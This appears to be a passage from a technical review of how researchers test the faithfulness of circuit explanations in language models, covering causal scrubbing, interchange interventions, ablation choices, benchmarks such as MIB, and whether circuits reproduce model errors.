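The second study tested a well-known explanation of induction, which is continuing a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. If a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", a model can predict "ley" by finding the earlier "urs" and copying what followed it. The explanation uses two kinds of head that also appear in the IOI circuit. A previous-token head marks each token with which token came before it, and an induction head in a later layer finds the token marked as following "urs" and copies it to the output.

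*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post from the same team, tested this in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers used only text where the latest token was one for which induction often helps. For their baseline, they replaced the two induction heads' outputs with outputs from other text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Loss recovered is therefore a share of the 0.053 that these heads contribute, and it can't be compared directly with the bracket model's scores, which have a different baseline.

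Under the standard explanation, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the tokens, and its keys come from the previous-token head. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the loss, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%. Testing all three claims together recovered only 35%.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 35% |
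| Adding the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Allowing keys and queries to use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leaving the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads completely intact | 91% |
| Instead, for queries only, treating those three heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| Adding exceptions for unusual behaviour of the previous-token head | 89% |

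The three other heads attend mostly to earlier copies of the current token. Leaving them intact gave the best score, but did so by making no claim about what they do. The researchers preferred the next version, which scored 86%, because it includes a specific description of what those heads do. The last version Chan and colleagues describe adds a rule that the previous-token head behaves differently around certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at "to" or a full stop.

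The standard explanation described real components, and head 1.6 does attend to the expected token in the Dursley example. An ablation would have confirmed that the induction heads matter, but scrubbing showed that they draw on many more sources than the explanation included. Specialists may have suspected this, since some people who had written about induction heads guessed the score roughly right when Redwood's researchers asked them.

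### Why a false hypothesis can pass

A low score shows that a hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. A high score is weaker evidence. Redwood's researchers compare causal scrubbing to an argument that later arguments can overturn, rather than to a formal proof.

One reason is that vague hypotheses pass easily. If *I* has a single node, "is the string balanced?", that corresponds to the whole bracket model, causal scrubbing swaps outputs only between strings with the same correct answer. The score is 100%, but we learn nothing about how the model works, just as when researchers call the whole model the circuit.

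Scrubbing also cannot show which of two features *A* detects if both occur on exactly the same inputs in the dataset. Even an imperfect correlation can hide a mistake. The first hypothesis about the bracket model left out the check on the opening bracket and still scored 88%. Chan and colleagues point out that they could not have known from this score alone that anything was missing.

The dataset also limits which swaps are possible. If a hypothesis allows swaps only between texts with the same first name at three particular positions, the dataset may contain no second text to swap with. Features that vary continuously cause a similar problem, because the algorithm requires exact agreement. Two inputs with values of 0.500 and 0.501 would not count as equivalent, even if the difference had no effect on any later component.

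Errors in a hypothesis can also cancel out. The Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit push against the right answer. If a hypothesis leaves them out, the test can scramble their signals, which can improve the model's predictions. If the hypothesis also leaves out something helpful, the gain and the loss can offset and produce a score near 100%.

Redwood's researchers found a less obvious case in the bracket model. Their first hypothesis about where head 2.1 gets its information recovered 77% of the loss. They then made it more specific by splitting the head's input at each position into separate terms and drawing the terms from different strings. A more specific hypothesis should usually score lower, but this one scored 84%. The likely reason is that stray signs of imbalance from one string now made up only part of the total, so they were less likely to flip the head's output. Chan and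 colleagues concluded that the improvement was not legitimate. The more specific hypothesis also allows researchers to draw all the terms from the same string, which brings the score back to 77%.

In the worst case, the test reveals the answer. For example, a model might play a game in which it can guess the last digit, 0 or 1, of a code it cannot compute, or pass and score 0. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The sensible strategy is to guess in easy rounds and pass in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if half the rounds are easy.

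A false hypothesis might be that the model's output represents its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. When the correct answer in a hard round is 1, this hypothesis allows a swap with an easy round in which the model guessed 1. The swap puts the correct answer into the hard round, although the model did not compute it. Half of the swaps in hard rounds would do this, and the average score would rise to about 2.6. Such a large rise would make researchers suspicious, but a smaller one could hide a drop in the score caused by other swaps.

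As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the bracket model, an opponent could require all the terms to come from the same string, which would expose the false gain from 77% to 84%. The proposal is incomplete because the two sides may redraw the model's graph in ways that nobody knows how to combine.

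The algorithm can also be very slow. Whenever a component feeds several others, the test must compute a separate version of it for each, because each route back to the input has its own random draws. Suppose a hypothesis includes two components in each layer, and each reads from both components in the layer before. Going back ten layers gives 2^10 = 1,024 routes, and going back twenty gives more than a million. The researchers acknowledged that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, and said they had tried several ways to fix this.

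### Tests that compare the model with the explanation

Causal scrubbing uses the human-readable graph only to determine which swaps are allowed, and doesn't compare the graph's outputs with the model's. Another line of research, much of it from Stanford, makes that comparison with a test called an interchange intervention.

The test needs two inputs, a base and a source. In the toy model, let the base be (5, 0, 4) and the source (1, 6, 2). A researcher patches *A*'s activation from the source into a run on the base. They then make the same change in the explanation by setting "is the first number greater than 3?" to "no", its value for the source. The second number in the base is 0, so the explanation now predicts "no". The test succeeds if the model's answer also changes from "yes" to "no".

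Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests that succeed:

interchange intervention accuracy = tests in which the model and the explanation agree ÷ all tests

Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the base and the source disagree on the feature that *A* should compute. It checks that the output stays the same after changes that should not matter, whereas an interchange intervention can also check that the output changes correctly when it should. High accuracy on interchange interventions still needs careful interpretation, because researchers have obtained perfect scores even on untrained networks by using a flexible enough mapping between model and explanation.

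The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. An explanation is an abstraction of a network if every intervention on the explanation has the same result as the matching intervention on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this theory as a common foundation for the field. It treats activation patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing as special cases, and allows for degrees of faithfulness as well as an exact match.

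Causal scrubbing still requires someone to propose an explanation and match its parts to the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong matches may miss a structure that is there. Causal scrubbing has the same limitation, so a low score for one hypothesis doesn't show that no simple explanation exists.

A third test, locally consistent abstraction, checks every component in the explanation as well as the output. It translates the activations that feed a component into the explanation's terms, computes what the component should produce, and compares this with what it does produce.

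It would be convenient to rank the three tests from lenient to strict, but no single order holds, because each of them accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. The order depends on what kind of error one is worried about:

| Error in the explanation | Most lenient | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong value at the output | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions and local consistency |
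| A wrong value inside the model that never affects the output | Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions | Local consistency |
| An important component left out | Interchange interventions on the remaining components | Causal scrubbing |

The toy model gives a simple example of each row. Suppose first that the explanation gets *D* backwards, so that *D* supposedly answers "yes" when neither number is greater than 3. The backwards explanation sorts the inputs into the same two groups as the correct one, so scrubbing allows the same swaps and gives the same score. An interchange intervention would fail every time, because the explanation and the model would give opposite answers.

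For the second row, suppose the explanation wrongly describes *C* as checking whether the third number is even, and *D* does not use *C*'s output. Swapping *C*'s activation never changes the answer, so neither scrubbing nor an interchange intervention can reveal the mistake. A step-by-step comparison would reveal it immediately.

In the last case, a researcher correctly describes *A* but does not identify *B*, the component that checks the second number. Interchange interventions on *A* would succeed because *B* would still work normally. Causal scrubbing treats any component without a role in the explanation as irrelevant, so it would give *B* a random input and the model would start to make mistakes. This matters for claims to understand a whole behaviour, because the worry is often that some parts have not been described. A researcher who relies on interchange interventions needs a separate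 test for those parts.

### Use since 2022

Causal scrubbing has not been widely adopted. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later called it a solid intellectual contribution with fairly low impact in a comment on the original post. Redwood Research also applied the method to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, and he described the results as mediocre. He wrote that the team's negative findings led it to stop doing interpretability research a few months later.

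Shlegeris suspects that other researchers avoid the test because it is annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad. He thinks the explanations really are unimpressive, and that no one has produced a very faithful, human-readable explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another participant in the discussion worried that the test sets too high a standard for what counts as a circuit. Both views are consistent with the induction results, where the standard explanation included the right kinds of component but recovered only 35% of the loss.

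The method has had some success on very small models. One researcher reported that an existing explanation of how a model does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) held up quite well, and others used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability challenges. GPT-2 small is the largest model with a result reported in the discussion. These results are weak evidence about frontier models, which are much larger and have far more routes through which information can flow. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues found that most interpretability studies still used ad hoc evaluations rather than a common test, which made it hard to compare methods or measure progress.

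Even when researchers have run the test, they have struggled to interpret the score. A few months after publication, a co-author wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. With lower scores, he could not tell whether an explanation lacked only a few details and was good enough for safety work, or was too incomplete to be useful. He proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

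## How much does the score depend on how the test is run?

The IOI circuit's score of 87% comes from one ablation test. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with small, reasonable changes to the procedure. Some versions gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

### Six choices in one test

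An ablation test involves at least six choices. The table lists the options that Miller and colleagues give, along with those that Wang and colleagues chose for IOI and Conmy and colleagues chose for ACDC.

| Choice | Options | IOI | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of the model | Heads and MLPs; queries, keys, values and MLPs; heads and single MLP neurons; learned features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
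| What to replace | A component's whole output (node); one connection (edge); a whole path from input to output (branch) | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero; noise; mean; resample | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All; only those in the explanation | Only those in the explanation | All |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run; restore a corrupted run | Corrupt | Corrupt |
| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit; outside it | Outside | Outside |

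These options allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations. Not all of them make sense, but researchers also have to choose a metric, which adds more combinations. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination.

### The IOI circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. A head in the circuit could still send its output along connections the explanation leaves out. Miller and colleagues changed this and several other details of the test.

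| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate all connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, but not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ignore the token positions in the explanation | Lower |
| Calculate the average activations from more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that put the repeated name first | Higher than with the other name first |

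The version of the test that best matches the explanation ablates connections and respects token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, even though it disables more of the model than the original test did. The extra connections it removes must, on balance, have pushed the model away from the right name, and the explanation leaves them out. Miller and colleagues think such results would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

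The baseline score, measured with the whole model ablated, also depends on the type of ablation. In another task, a model has to say whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Mean-ablating the whole model leaves it right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. If the whole model is resample-ablated instead, it is never right, because the replacement activations come from an athlete in a different sport and point to that sport. The published circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. The original study only set out to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this score doesn't refute it.

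### Average first, or divide first?

Researchers can turn the same measurements into a score in two ways. They can average the logit differences over all prompts and then divide the circuit's average by the model's, or they can divide for each prompt and then average the percentages. Here is an invented example with three prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
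| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 500% |
| Average | 3.07 | 2.67 | 218% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.67 ÷ 3.07, or 87%, while the average of the ratios is 218%. On the third prompt, the full model's margin for the right answer is only 0.2, and dividing by such a small number turns a modest difference into a huge percentage. If the circuit had scored −1.0 on that prompt instead of 1.0, the ratio of the averages would be 65% and the average of the ratios would be −115%.

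Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts before dividing. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the IOI circuit's score was much higher, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Averaging first is more stable, but it gives most weight to prompts on which the model is confident, so it can hide failures on the others.

### Whether the better circuit still wins

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that changing how the test is run changes how circuits rank as well as their scores, which matters when researchers use the scores to choose between circuits. They swapped some components of published circuits for others to make many circuits of equal size. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit that better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts also had the higher faithfulness score.

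On the task of completing a year range, scores based on resample ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs. With zero ablation this rose to 53.4%, about the same as chance, and the circuits that scored higher were on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than those they were compared with. But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. In comparisons between the published IOI circuit and an altered one, mean ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 33.9% of pairs, and zero ablation did so in only 3.9%.

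Geng and colleagues also used resample ablation to decide which circuit was better, which gives resample-based scores an advantage. Even so, the worse circuit got the better resample-based score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on the four language-model tasks. The likely reason is that ablation changes the inputs to the components inside the circuit, so some circuits score well because they can handle unusual inputs. When the researchers restored selected signals from the intact model for 100 of the wrongly ranked pairs, the ranking reversed in 96.

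### When the true program is known

Researchers can look for the right ablation by testing a model whose mechanism is already known. They can build one with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One compiled program takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

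The compiled model has a direct connection from its input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses only one piece of information from this connection, the position of each letter in the string. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

- Resample ablation replaces the signal with one from another string. The third letter is still in third place, so the position information is unchanged and the model works as before. The connection is not needed.
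- Zero ablation wipes out the position information, and the model fails. The connection is needed.

Conmy and colleagues included this connection in the circuit they treated as correct, but the three search methods they compared used or approximated resample ablation. The methods therefore scored lower for leaving out a connection that had no effect in their tests. Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the reference circuit and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, as ACDC already did. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Conmy and colleagues had already reported perfect recovery when ACDC patched with zeros.

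The compiled program's function is undisputed, but its two reference circuits differ because one contains everything the model needs to produce its answer, while the other contains only what makes the answer differ between strings. Similarly, a zero-ablation test of IOI, unlike the original test, also covers how the model predicts that a name should come next.

The score also depends on which inputs supply the replacement activations. Commenting on the online summary by Miller and colleagues, a reader pointed out that mean ablation with averages from ordinary web text should work much like zero ablation, because those averages contain nothing specific to the task. The person who replied agreed that the summary's wording had been imprecise. The choice of inputs could leave a serious gap in a safety claim. If researchers tested a circuit for refusing harmful requests by resampling only from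 other harmful requests, the circuit could pass without the components that recognise harm.

Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim. Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections, and those who assign parts of the circuit to particular token positions should keep those positions distinct in the test. The other choices often have no single right answer, so researchers have to state which task they expect the circuit to perform.

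### A common benchmark

Another response is to have everyone run the same test. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) provides four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each input is paired with fixed other inputs for patching, and part of the test data is private.

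The benchmark compares methods for finding circuits by scoring them at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness score, with the floor subtracted, of a circuit containing a share *k* of the connections, the two summary measures are:

CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. It rises when a circuit overshoots the full model, so it suits a search for components that help with the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, treats overshooting as an error and suits a search for everything that affects the behaviour, including components that hinder it. A perfect CMD is 0. These are some of the CMD results:

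| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Real patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
| Edge attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Edge attribution patching, resample ablation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs version) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
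| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG did best overall in *MIB*. Methods that select whole components did badly, because each component brings many connections with it. In GPT-2 small, searching with resample ablation did much better than searching with mean ablation, because the benchmark also uses resample ablation to evaluate circuits. A high rank in *MIB* is evidence that a method works well for this kind of test, but it doesn't show that the test suits a particular claim.

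A low CMD is also weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits, because the formula gives every percentage point of connections equal weight. A method that recovered nothing with less than 2% of the connections and everything with more would have a CMD of about 0.02, one of the best results in the table. Yet the IOI circuit is meant to be only a tiny fraction of the model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows that both measures can rank a method that needs large circuits and then scores above 1 ahead of one that succeeds with small circuits. It proposes capping the score at 1 and adding a measure of necessity.

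A separate part of *MIB* compares methods for locating a concept, such as the position of the right answer in a list, inside a model. It scores them mostly by interchange intervention accuracy. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed explanation to learn where the concept is. Features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into more readable parts, were no better than the raw activation values. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods with more flexible, nonlinear mappings. The earlier caution about flexible mappings applies to these gains.

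### Keeping the score between 0 and 1

The usual ratio is especially unstable for a single prompt, where there is no averaging to keep the denominator away from zero. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit behind one answer at a time, and propose a bounded score called Normalized Deviation Faithfulness:

bounded score = 1 − min(|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| ÷ |*F*(*M*) − *F*(corrupted)|, 1)

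Here *F*(corrupted) is the full model's result on the corrupted prompt. The bounded score equals the usual score, measured from the same floor, when that score is between 0 and 1. A score of 1.32 becomes 0.68, because overshooting by 0.32 counts as much as falling short by 0.32. Anything below 0 or above 2 becomes 0.

They give three examples from a marketing exam, using circuits from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. *F* is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

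| Question | Model | Model, corrupted prompt | Circuit | Usual score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

Recalculating from the rounded figures gives slightly different scores. On the first question, the model slightly disfavours the right option and the circuit favours it, so a score of 2.15 would be a strange way to describe success. The bounded score handles this case well but is less convincing on the second question, where the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the original. The corruption hasn't removed what the model needs to answer, so the comparison has no sensible lower reference point, but a score of 0.68 doesn't reveal this problem.

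Bounding the score also loses information, because a 0 can mean that the circuit greatly overshoots the model or that it prefers the wrong answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, therefore reports negative scores without clipping them.

There is some evidence that the bounded score tracks something useful. Wu and Barez generated ten circuits for each of 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed gender bias, then disabled gender-related features in the best-scoring and worst-scoring circuits. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst. Their headline result is an average bounded score of about 0.6 on exam questions for circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections. However, they picked each circuit as the highest-scoring of ten on a question and then reported its score on that same question, which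 tends to inflate the average.

### What to report with a score

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) both require a circuit to recover at least 85% of the model's performance, but they measure recovery differently, so a circuit that passes one test could easily fail the other. The animacy study patches clean activations into a corrupted prompt and averages the percentages over prompt pairs. In the other study's refusal experiments, the corrupted run uses the same harmful prompt as the clean run but removes an internal direction associated with refusing.

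For a reader to interpret a faithfulness score, it needs to come with:

- all six choices about the ablation, including the inputs that supplied the replacement activations and how many there were
- the metric, the floor and the order of averaging and dividing, with any values outside 0 to 1 left visible
- the size of the circuit, what counts towards that size, and any components left running outside it
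- how the researchers chose the circuit, and whether they tested it on separate data
- the score of random circuits of the same size
- the spread of scores across prompts and repeated searches.

Some researchers already compare circuits with random ones or repeat the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scored higher than all 100. Repeating the search matters because Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies considerably from one input to another. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), most of 23 repeated searches gave identical results, but one IOI circuit grew from 18 connections to 67 at the same accuracy.

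The 87% for IOI is a ratio of averages with no floor subtracted. The circuit tested consists of 26 heads at their assigned positions plus every MLP. The other heads were mean-ablated, meaning their outputs were replaced with averages over about seven three-name sentences per template.

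## Can a high average score hide the cases that matter?

The IOI circuit matches the full model fairly well on average, but not on many individual prompts. When Miller and colleagues scored each prompt separately, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points.

An average can look good because very high and very low scores balance out. If the model's margin were the same on every prompt, a circuit that scored 174% on half the prompts and 0% on the rest would also average 87%. Miller and colleagues therefore think a good circuit's score should vary little between prompts, and they encourage researchers to evaluate the worst case as well as the average.

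### Searching for the worst inputs

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model. They tested three published circuits: IOI, the year-range task, and a "docstring" task in which a small transformer reads a Python function and names the next parameter that its documentation should describe. For each task they took 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and ran the circuit on all million combinations, with resample ablation of every connection outside it. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's.

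| KL divergence | IOI | Docstring | Year range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Worst pair | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Worst pair, in standard deviations above the mean | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

The test is harsher than it would be with the IOI dataset's original pairs of prompts. In those pairs, a clean prompt and its corrupted partner differ only in the names, but here the place and the object could differ too.

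The IOI prompts on which the circuit did worst often involved a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but active in romantic ones. Their dataset contained only eight objects, so the circuit may do just as badly on others. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to output "file" even though the word did not appear in the clean prompt.

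The year-range circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Those cases were also predictable. If a war began in a year ending in 94, its end year can have only a few two-digit endings, but a corrupted prompt with a year ending in 01 allows almost all of them, so the two sets of probabilities are bound to differ a lot.

A researcher who draws 1,049 independent pairs and ranks them by divergence can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of all pairs diverge more than the sixth-largest value. This follows from a formula that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove. Lowering the 1% to 0.1% and raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 31,236 pairs. These guarantees cover only the distribution that the pairs came from, and they don't limit how much the remaining 1% or 0.1% might diverge.

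### The model's own mistakes

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes on ordinary prompts. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts, and it ranked the wrong name above the correct one on 884 of them. They then tested several circuits on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right.

They report two figures for each circuit. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's mistakes on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. With mean ablation, the results were:

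| Circuit | Faithfulness score | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The 26 heads score 0.96 here instead of 0.87 because the test setup is different. Edge Pruning learns through training which connections to keep. All three automated methods searched for a circuit that matched the model's output probabilities, with no extra reward for right answers, but their circuits still missed most of the errors.

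The errors are so rare that they hardly affect an average. For the 26-head circuit, overall agreement with the model on the 100,000 prompts would be

(99,116 × 0.995 + 884 × 0.152) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 98.8%

For the other three circuits, the same calculation gives between 96.5% and 98.6%. A circuit can therefore miss most of the model's errors and still agree with it about 98% of the time. A rule that the model always picks the right name would score 99.1%, higher than all four circuits, without predicting any of the model's mistakes.

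There are only two names to choose from, so whenever the circuit fails to reproduce one of the model's errors, it gives the right answer. This makes the 26-head circuit slightly more accurate than the model, with about 99.4% of prompts correct compared with the model's 99.1%.

A circuit's error agreement can rise just because the circuit has become less reliable, since choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the errors. With resample ablation, the 26 heads reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but their correct agreement dropped to 91.2%. The two figures therefore need to appear together.

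A circuit can reproduce a model's errors about as often as its right answers. In the docstring task, where the model is wrong on 35% of prompts and has 14 possible answers, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. The measure needs a reasonable number of errors, so Zhang and colleagues left out the year-range task, where the model's top answer is always acceptable, and *MIB*'s addition task, which had only seven errors.

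### Larger models and close calls

Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on science questions and subtraction from *MIB*, with Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Gemma-2 was wrong on 38.4% of the harder science questions used to find its circuits. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Errors were common here, so their rarity can't fully explain the gap. The circuits for this task also had a CMD of about 0.05, close to the perfect score of 0, so the benchmark's summary measure barely reflected this gap.

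A less worrying explanation is that models make many of their mistakes when their top two answers are nearly tied, and then even a small difference between circuit and model can change which one ranks first. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a correct answer for which the model's top two candidates were about as close.

| Circuit | Correct agreement, all prompts | Correct agreement, equally close calls | Error agreement |
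|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 heads | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1, 2% of connections | 80.0% | 46.7% | 54.9% |

Close calls account for the entire gap for Llama-3.1 at this circuit size, but for very little of the gap for the 26-head IOI circuit. Gemma-2 on the easier science questions falls in between, with close calls leaving 15 to 21 percentage points of the gap unexplained at three of the circuit sizes. The evidence that circuits have a particular problem with errors is therefore strong for IOI in GPT-2 small and mixed for the larger models. Even the Llama-3.1 circuit, whose gap is fully explained by close calls, misses 45% of the mistakes, which is a problem for anyone who wants to predict them.

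### Recovering the missing errors

One possible remedy is to give errors more weight when searching for the circuit. In a separate experiment with ACDC on IOI, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the 100,000 prompts above, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer right answers. Searching on equal numbers of errors and right answers reduced correct agreement by a similar amount.

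Restoring components that the explanation had left out worked much better. Zhang and colleagues started from the 26 heads, considered 3,574 possible additions (each a head at a particular position in the sentence), and kept 63. They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. Agreement on the errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

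The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors than the smaller one but 106 fewer of its right answers, so overall agreement with the model rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%. The two circuits look almost the same on average agreement, although the larger one reproduces five times as many of the model's errors.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from size alone, or from a general bias towards the wrong name. Random additions with the same structure gave error agreement of 17% to 41%. Adding a constant bias towards the repeated name, strong enough to lose the same number of right answers, gave 20%. Both figures were also higher for the larger circuit under resample ablation. But it has more than three times as many parts as the original, and on another 5,200 prompts its correct agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 the researchers had meant to allow.

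They also traced how the added heads produce the 137 recovered mistakes. One of the prompts is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which the model completes with "Courtney". The added heads carry information about the object, here the bone, to the S-Inhibition heads and change the signal these heads send. The Name Movers then attend more to the repeated name and copy it. Patching only this altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 mistakes.

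To check that the object matters, the researchers replaced what attention heads read from its position with what the same heads would have read from the word "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap but kept the S-Inhibition heads' outputs as they were before it, 68 of those corrections disappeared, which means that much of the object's influence passes through these heads. A different route, in which first-layer heads change how later heads recognise the correct name, was enough to reproduce 35 of the mistakes.

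These results and the earlier finding about kisses and necklaces came from different methods, but both suggest that the object affects the model's answer. The object has no role in Wang and colleagues' explanation. Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of the object is responsible, and they have not shown that other circuits miss errors for similar reasons.

### New versions of the task

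The test prompts so far have had the same form as those used to find the circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) kept the tasks the same but changed the form of the prompts, writing 32 variants of four tasks. For example, they wrote IOI prompts with three people instead of two, or with passive sentences. They found a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1, leaving out tasks that a model could not do well.

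They then tested each circuit on related variants. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The results for 136 pairs of variants were:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
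| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model is given a list of which object is in which box and must output the contents of one box. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen2.5 using prompts that asked about the first object in the list. Its faithfulness score was 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth. Most people would call this the same task, and a researcher who tested only the first position would have reported an excellent score. Smaller shortfalls also count as failures in the table if they exceed the noise.

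Pooling different kinds of prompts would not necessarily expose the problem. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 using an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The search had probably combined two mechanisms into one circuit, which nobody could have detected from the good scores alone.

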